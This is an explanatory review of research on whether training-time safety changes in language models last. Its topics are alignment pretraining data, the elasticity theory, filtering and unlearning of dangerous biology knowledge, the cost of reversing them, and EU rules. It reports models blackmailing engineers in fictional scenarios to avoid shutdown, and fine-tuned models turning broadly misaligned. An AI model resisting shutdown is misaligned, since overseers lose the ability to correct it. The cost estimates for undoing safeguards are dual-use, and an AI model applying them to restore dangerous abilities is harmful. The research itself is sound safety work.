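| Bad examples at the end only | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

Good examples throughout training cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent in the base model. After identical post-training and with the same HHH prompt, the rate was 34 per cent without those examples and 9 per cent with them. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions, where the base model's rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent and the post-trained model's from 31 to 7. Since no documents came from the textbook, the models can't simply have memorised the answers to those questions. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so this is a modest test of how widely the disposition applies.

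Filtering also helped, which counts against a strong form of O'Brien's hypothesis. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the base rate from 45 to 31 per cent, and some of the difference remained after post-training. Adding good examples worked much better, and combining the two methods brought little further benefit.

Under the neutral prompt, the model with good examples throughout got slightly worse in post-training, from 9.2 to 12.4 per cent. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in post-training, which mostly dealt with toxicity and dangerous requests from users. The same mismatch makes the main result less surprising. Post-training hardly improved the ordinary model under the neutral prompt, so it did little to train the behaviour these questions measure. OLMo 2, a publicly available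 model of similar size that had no such documents added, scored 7.7 per cent with the HHH prompt, so a different training recipe can reach the same level.

#### When the documents arrive

Documents added late had the largest effect on the base model. Half a billion tokens at the end of training brought misaligned choices below 1 per cent, while ten times as many spread throughout training brought them to 9 per cent. This would be convenient for developers, who could adjust an existing model instead of training a new one. Each of these small models cost an estimated $35,000 to train.

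But the late effects were also less stable. Under the neutral prompt, the model with good examples only at the end lost 13.5 points in post-training and the one with good examples only in midtraining lost 14, compared with 3 for the model that had them throughout. A developer who compared only base models would have picked the late method, which was clearly ahead before post-training but slightly behind afterward.

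The model given bad examples throughout was the worst of the four main versions as a base model, but after post-training it was better than the ordinary model, at 21 per cent against 34 with the HHH prompt. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior made that behavior easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. The models given bad examples late don't fit this explanation well, since they stayed worse than the ordinary model after the same post-training.

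Something other than the bad examples may explain the result of that run. The model's rate of misaligned choices dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of bad examples in its training data had not changed. The team found no obvious mistake in its set-up to explain this, and lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Until someone repeats them, this one model is weak evidence that bad examples help.

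### What happens under further fine-tuning

Others may train a model further after its original developer finishes post-training, so Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining data. This is good evidence that the disposition survives ordinary fine-tuning, on more than twice as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used. But the test was gentle, because none of the new data concerned values and some of it repeated questions from midtraining.

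In a harsher test, the team fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This kind of narrow harmful training causes emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad behavior in one area starts behaving badly in many others. All four models became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining data consistently helped. After training on financial advice, the model pretrained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

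Training on the advice datasets changed how the models answered questions about ruling the world, even though the datasets contained nothing on that subject. This is what one would expect if the models could already behave badly and fine-tuning only had to make them do so more often. Facts about biology seem to be different, because a filtered model has to learn them one by one.

Ordinary training can also remove the effect of such documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that used Tice's documents in midtraining. The misaligned documents made the model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effects tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same.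 Tice's team did not use reasoning post-training, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that the disposition is narrower and less durable than the fall from 45 to 9 per cent implies.

Other results from Tice's models suggest that the effect is narrow. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on personality tests. Stories about kind and loyal AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked far less well than documents about the particular dilemmas in the test.

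#### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals because ordinary post-training data rarely mentions it, so later training would be unlikely to strengthen or oppose it. They trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with concern for animals, and another copy on questions with compassionate answers. They tested both on 26 questions about animal welfare, using another language model as the judge, and then continued with ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals.

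| Unrelated samples | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The document-trained model's score fell 29 points after 2,500 unrelated samples, a large drop for so little training. By 5,000 samples, it had lost its advantage over the model trained on questions and answers. But the last row doesn't show that the compassion training had worn off in either model, because it compares two models that had both trained on material in favor of animals. Both scores had also risen since the previous test. The right control is a model trained on neither set of material. The closest one in the study was trained on documents about urban density. After instruction tuning, the animal model's responses still showed more compassion for people than this control's did.

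Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from Tice's because they added documents to a model that had already been instruction-tuned. That can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion scores in another of their experiments, which started from a base model. The amount of data is a more likely reason. Their documents came to about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the smallest amount in Tice's experiments, and they trained with LoRA.

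### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

One theory uses the amount of data behind a disposition to predict whether it will last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that after further fine-tuning, a model tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. The theory covers both good and bad behavior, so a toxic base model should become toxic again after its developer has corrected it, and a well-behaved one should recover from bad fine-tuning.

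The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means shorter files. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets at once does best by favoring the largest. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller amount of new data. The theorem states that as D₃ grows, compression changes at rates related by

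change on D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × change on D₁,

up to a constant factor, where |D| is the size of a dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one. For the Olmo 3 models, the ratio of pretraining to post-training data would be about 130.

An example with invented numbers shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose a model learns only how often to refuse a certain request. The pretraining data contain 1,000 examples, half of them refusals, and the alignment data contain 10, of which 9 are refusals. A model that fits all 1,010 examples refuses 50.40 per cent of the time. One new example of compliance lowers this to 50.35 per cent. The average loss on the alignment data rises by 0.00079. The loss on the pretraining data changes by 0.000007, about a hundred times less, because the model already fits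 the larger dataset almost as well as it can and a small shift barely affects the loss there.

The example also shows a problem with applying the theorem to fine-tuning. The theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, which in this case refuses half the time, as if alignment had barely happened. Developers train on the alignment data last, which might produce a model that refuses 90 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't account for the order of training, so it can't show that this second model will return to 50 per cent. It also relies on an assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts, which the researchers list as its main theoretical limitation.

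#### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test for resistance to alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models and saved three successive versions. They then trained earlier versions on later ones' answers, and later versions on earlier ones' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to 0.10. This fits a pull towards pretraining, but there are simpler possible explanations. The earlier versions' answers may be easier to predict, or a model may easily return to a state it has recently passed through.

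To test for rebound, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data (between 2 and 3 trillion tokens).

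This shows that a little opposing data can quickly undo a lot of alignment, which matters in practice whatever the reason. It supports the theorem less strongly, for two reasons. The negative examples taught the models to be negative, so the fall may not be a return to pretraining. Also, if alignment data act like a spring that gets stiffer as the amount of data grows, models trained on more positive examples should have changed less, but they fell faster.

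#### Testing elasticity against Tice's models

Unrelated fine-tuning is a cleaner test because it doesn't push the model in either direction. If elasticity were strong, the 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming should have moved Tice's models back towards their base models. The ordinary model and the one trained on good examples were already close to their base models, so they had little room to move back. The model with bad examples throughout is more informative, since post-training had taken it from 51 per cent to 27 per cent. Tice and colleagues saw no return to base-model levels and conclude that this set-up gave no evidence of elasticity.

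Dataset size also can't explain the timing results. The model given good examples only in midtraining and the one given them only at the end were trained on about the same number of synthetic tokens, but after post-training one made misaligned choices 20 per cent of the time and the other 14 per cent. Dataset size can't explain why knowledge and dispositions would last differently either, since the compression argument applies equally to any text. Pretraining clearly leaves lasting tendencies, including the social stereotypes that Yahia and colleagues found to be broadly stable through post-training. But these studies give little reason to think that a model returns to such tendencies by itself once training has changed them.

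### Dispositions that post-training never reached

A bad disposition can seem to return when post-training never touched it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this in its Claude models. According to a summary in *How Anthropic aligns its models*, the behavior came from the pretrained model, and standard post-training left it in place because it used chat conversations and did not cover tool use. Salman and colleagues found something similar in image models, where a bias survived because none of the fine-tuning pictures involved it.

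*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* explains that training on scenarios similar to a test's stops the behavior the test measures but doesn't reduce misalignment on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that was less like the test. Teaching a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories of AIs behaving well, though such stories had done little for Tice's much smaller models.

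This is evidence that a disposition can spread to new situations, as it must to survive in an application the developer never foresaw. It doesn't measure how much further training the disposition can withstand. The failure of training on similar scenarios also suggests that durability tests can mislead if they stay close to the training data. A good disposition may seem to have lasted when the model never had it in most situations.

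### Separating precision from rarity

O'Brien's hypothesis combines precision and rarity. The filtered knowledge was both precise and rare, while toxicity is vague and common. Experiments so far have mostly compared rare facts with common dispositions, so they can't show which property makes filtering last.

An experimenter could test knowledge and dispositions separately by pretraining models on documents about an invented shop. The knowledge would be the prices in its catalogue, and the disposition would be its sales assistant's habit of recommending the more expensive of two equally good products. For each, one set of base models would train on a few hundred documents and another on enough to make up 1 per cent of pretraining. Control models would train on none, as if filtering had been perfect, and a further set would train on documents about an assistant who recommends the cheaper product.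 All the models would then get the same post-training, including examples of honest advice, and each version would need several runs.

The experimenter would then fine-tune every model on unrelated material, and separately on small samples of the prices or of the sales habit. Testing the models on prices left out of the samples would show whether they were recalling the catalogue. The experimenter would also need to test the habit in settings unlike a shop.

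If precision is what matters, the control models should learn the habit from a few examples but never produce a price they haven't seen, no matter how common the documents were in the other models' training data. If rarity matters, filtering should protect about as well against a rare habit as against rare facts, and poorly against common habits or facts. If elasticity matters, unrelated fine-tuning alone should bring the habit back after post-training has suppressed it, most strongly in the models trained on the most documents about it.

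## How much durability is enough, and who trains the model last

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood more than ten times as much targeted fine-tuning as post-training safeguards did, but the whole test needed only two processors and less than a day. Filtering is therefore one of the most durable safeguards for a model with public weights, yet many individuals could afford to attack it. Researchers can accept these measurements and still disagree about whether filtering counts as having an effect.

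How much durability is enough depends largely on who might try to reverse the change. A safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning still protects most users, but if it is cheap to reverse on purpose, it does little to stop someone who wants the missing knowledge and can train a model. Estimating the cost of reversal is more useful than calling a change durable or fragile, as long as the estimate includes everything that person would have to pay for.

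### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Aaron Maiwald and colleagues measured this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters, and can then help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Such models are useful in biotechnology but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data.

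The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, or 4.8 per cent of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or about 0.1 per cent.

Filtering made every model worse at predicting the hidden letters in viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. A second test measured the correlation between the models' rankings of mutations and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only by 0.071 when the team had removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

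These averages hide differences between viral families. In the largest model, about three quarters of the damage to letter prediction came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. On the mutation test, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering made a difference. Filtering can only remove an ability the model would otherwise have had, and even the unfiltered models predicted many viral proteins poorly.

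### What it cost to recover the ability

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it first matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the computing cost is about

6ND / (operations per hour) × (price per hour).

Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an H100, a processor widely used for AI, costs $4 an hour and that training would run at 34 per cent of the chip's top speed. At that speed, it performs about 1.2 exaFLOPs, or 1.2 billion billion operations, an hour. The table shows the training needed to recover letter prediction after the strictest filtering. The token counts are calculated from the number of training steps, and the ranges arise because the team tested each model only at intervals.

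| Parameters | ExaFLOPs | Computing cost | Fine-tuning tokens (millions) | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | about $1 | 260–390 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | about $14 | 920–1,050 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 790–1,310 | 0.25–0.42% |

The two smallest models had recovered by the first test, at a cost of a few cents. Pretraining the largest model would have cost about $19,000 at the same prices, so removing the filter's effect cost less than half a per cent as much. Recovering the mutation rankings cost even less.

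The researchers conclude that larger models need more tokens to recover because they start further behind, even though they learn faster. The results clearly show this increase in tokens between 150 and 650 million parameters. The token ranges for the two largest sizes overlap. Total computation rose by a factor of three to six, but each token took about four times as much computation, which could explain the whole increase.

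The filter held up much better against fine-tuning on permitted data. The team fine-tuned the largest models on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, then tested them on viral ones. The filtered model's correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap only shrank from about 0.116 to 0.091, and nearly four fifths of the filter's effect on this test remained.

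The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same design. They stopped well short of the usual amount of training for that design, while the effect of filtering was still growing. They also measured predictions about proteins, which are an uncertain guide to whether a model could help someone cause harm.

### Why two studies disagree about scale

As models grew, the share of pretraining needed for recovery rose in the protein study but fell in Rathi and Radford's. The difference in training budgets alone could explain this contrast.

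Maiwald's team pretrained models of every size on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share rises whenever the number of fine-tuning tokens does. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, following a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 1.2 billion tokens for their smallest model and 36 billion for their largest. Because the pretraining data grew thirtyfold, the share could fall even if larger models needed more fine-tuning tokens.

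If the protein models had followed the 20-token rule in pretraining but needed the same numbers of fine-tuning tokens, the model with 150 million parameters would have had 3 billion pretraining tokens, and recovery would have taken 9 to 13 per cent of that. The model with 3 billion parameters would have had 60 billion, and recovery would have taken 1 to 2 per cent. The percentage would then have fallen with model size, reversing the trend. This is an illustration rather than a prediction, because real models pretrained on fewer tokens would probably need different amounts of fine-tuning.

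The cost of restoring an ability depends on the total computation required, not on what share of pretraining that is. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, which were also trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, needed roughly 100,000 tokens to recover at every size from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. If the number of tokens stays about the same, the cost still rises in proportion to model size. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if a model a hundred times the size of their largest needed no more tokens, recovery would cost about $8,000, which might stop a hobbyist but which a company or government could easily afford.

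### The price for a filtered language model

O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning run used 305 million tokens, or 0.055 per cent of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Their four runs took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run takes close to ten processor-hours and costs about $50 at $5 an hour. The formula above gives nearly the same answer. With 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, the run takes 12.6 exaFLOPs, or a little over ten processor-hours.

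Maiwald's team concludes that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted for the whole run. The $50 is the price of the longest test so far, and complete recovery could cost more. Even if recovery took ten times as much training, the computing would cost only about $500.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about their own result. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost. So a safeguard that lasts ten times as long as another may stop few additional people if computing power is the only obstacle.

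### Data and expertise may cost more than computing

O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be finding good training data. They fine-tuned on text from WMDP, the project that also produced their test questions. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its documents and tests. O'Brien's team suggests that collecting comparable data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. By that estimate, computing would make up less than one per cent of the total cost.

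The $200,000 figure supports this argument only loosely. It covers test questions as well as training documents, and WMDP deals with cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology. The material is also a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, which could be much harder to find. On the other hand, nobody has measured how dataset quality affects recovery speed, so a cheaper, worse dataset might be enough. One group could also assemble a dataset and share it, so that others wouldn't have to pay the full price.

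Data costs also vary greatly between subjects. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so Maiwald's team excluded the cost of finding them from its estimate. For someone who already knows how to train protein models, $80 may therefore be close to the full cost. The team also accepts that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

If data are the main obstacle, controlling access to them could protect a model better than making it slightly slower to learn. The protein experiments give some support for this. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, it became worse at those families but stayed about as good at the rest. The model had evidently relied on examples from each family and could not easily generalize from one to another. Restricting access to a small amount of data might therefore limit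 a dangerous ability without much harm to other research.

### When the provider keeps the weights

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service receives the customer's data, trains the model on its own computers and keeps the resulting weights, so it can repair a safeguard that the customer's training has damaged. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this that takes little compute.

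Their unlearning method, K-FADE, looks for the change to the weights that makes the model worse on the forget set while disturbing its answers on the retain set as little as possible. For a small change δ to the weights, the disturbance is approximately

½ δᵀGδ,

where G is a table that records how sensitive the model's answers on the retain set are to changes in the weights. If g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, the best direction for the change is G⁻¹g. This makes large changes where the retain set is insensitive and small ones where it is sensitive.

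In a hypothetical model with two weights, changing either has the same effect on the forget set, but the retain set is 100 times more sensitive to the first. A plain gradient step would change both weights equally, while the K-FADE step changes the first only a hundredth as much as the second. For the same increase in loss on the forget set, the K-FADE step disturbs the retain set about a twenty-fifth as much as the plain step.

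For a real model, G would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights, which is far too large to store. K-FADE approximates it one layer at a time, combining two much smaller tables for each layer. In tests on Zephyr, eight of these steps cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.3 to 30.1 per cent, close to what guessing would score. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.4 to 57.2 per cent. The method also changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less than RMU did.

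The unlearning still didn't last. When the researchers fine-tuned models treated with K-FADE, RMU and a third method, ELM, for 200 steps, nearly all the biology performance returned. Training on harmless biology papers was enough to undo K-FADE, and Wikipedia articles were enough to undo RMU and ELM. Dang and colleagues had found that variants of RMU survived training on Wikipedia articles in the same Zephyr model, so a provider can't assume that a safeguard that passes one test with harmless data will pass another.

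However, a provider can save the change that unlearning made to each weight and add it again after fine-tuning:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

Reapplying the changes takes one addition per weight and no further training. It lowered the biology scores again, even for models that the researchers had fine-tuned on material from the forget set. Reapplying K-FADE's changes worked better than reapplying those of the other methods, but it restored only part of the original effect. A provider would also have to check that this had not damaged what the customer paid for.

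A hosted model's safeguard is therefore best judged by how well it works after the provider has repaired it. The provider can rerun its safety tests after each fine-tuning job and refuse to offer a model that fails. It can also screen users' requests, which helps even when the model has the knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. Fast relearning would help here, because the developer could train the missing subject back into the filtered model instead of pretraining a second one.

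### When anyone can download the weights

Once a developer has released the weights, it can't make anyone reapply a safeguard, run a safety test or filter requests. McKinney and colleagues accept that K-FADE does not defend models whose weights have been released. The safeguard has to last through whatever training other people choose, and the developer cannot withdraw copies they have already downloaded.

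If one person restores a dangerous ability and publishes the new weights, others can get it without paying for the data or training. How hard the ability is to restore for the most capable person willing to try therefore matters more than how hard it is for a typical user. Filtering makes restoring it harder than unlearning does, but may still only delay its spread.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. A developer could still reasonably release a filtered model if the remaining danger were small or the benefits large. But if the developer's safety case requires that nobody can restore the ability, no method meets that standard in current experiments.

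### Europe's threshold for people who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, usually the companies that develop them. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission first published this threshold in 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still gave it in August 2026.

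For a single model, the share of computing is about the same as the share of tokens, so the threshold can be compared with the experiments in tokens. One third of O'Brien and colleagues' 550 billion tokens is 183 billion, which is 600 times as many as in their longest fine-tuning run. At the same prices, that much training would cost about $30,000 instead of $50. For the largest protein model, the threshold would be at least 80 times the training that restored its ability to predict viral proteins.

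These comparisons only show proportions, since neither model would normally count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, whose criteria are more than 10²³ operations in training and an ability to generate language, images or video. Training O'Brien's model took about 2 × 10²² operations. But the experiments give no sign that restoring an ability in a larger model would take anywhere near a third of its original training compute.

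*General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that one third is a rule of thumb and that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission also says that its guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. A regulator could therefore argue that a small amount of fine-tuning had significantly changed a model's capabilities, which would surprise someone who relied on the rule of thumb.

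When the person modifying a model can't know or estimate how much computing the original took, fixed thresholds apply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The threshold is one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 2,600 times the computing in O'Brien's longest run.

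The rules differ for the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that any later fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's life, however much computing it uses. The developer's duties therefore continue through its own updates. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission has had more power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

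### Who should be responsible

The case for giving most of the responsibility to the original developer is strongest for dangerous knowledge. Nobody else can filter the pretraining data, and filtering has to start early to work well. When Rathi and Radford started 40 per cent of the way through training, filtering was about ten times less effective than when they filtered from the start. The developer can also test a safeguard once for thousands of customers, many of whom would not know how to test for knowledge of dangerous viruses.

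But a developer can't control what other people do with released weights. If the law held it responsible for every later modification, its only safe choice might be to release nothing, since $50 of computing might be enough to reverse its best safeguard. A more workable duty would be to report which changes it made and how much fine-tuning those changes withstood, both on ordinary customer data and on the removed material.

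Responsibility for bias fits better with the company that builds the application, which chooses the fine-tuning data, knows whom the product will affect and can measure how it treats them. Testing the base model can't replace that measurement, because intrinsic bias predicts extrinsic bias poorly. Under the AI Act, a company below the one-third threshold is not the provider of a model, but it can still have duties as the provider of an application.

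Downstream duties work less well for dangerous knowledge. Someone who deliberately restores it is unlikely to report it, and a company that restores it by accident may not know that the original model had a safeguard. The Commission also has a reason to spare most companies that fine-tune models, since full duties would burden many harmless projects.

Sharing the responsibility would address the accidental cases. The developer would tell customers what it had removed and give them a short test, which would use harmless questions if the subject was dangerous. Customers would run the test after fine-tuning and report any large change. If the developer did the fine-tuning as a service, it would run the test itself and reapply the safeguard if necessary.

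Current European rules provide part of this. Developers must tell companies that build on their models about the models' intended uses and how the training data was sourced and selected, which should cover filtering. The European Commission's list does not include unlearning or how long a safeguard lasts. Developers of free and open-source models may also be exempt from providing this information unless the model poses systemic risk, although others can modify these models most freely.

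A threshold based on test results would fit the evidence better than one based on the amount of computing used. One company could use a third of the original computing to teach a model Finnish without weakening any safeguard, while another could restore a dangerous ability with a tiny fraction of that. Testing every modified model would cost more than measuring computing, so regulators could require tests only for models whose developers had reported removing something dangerous.
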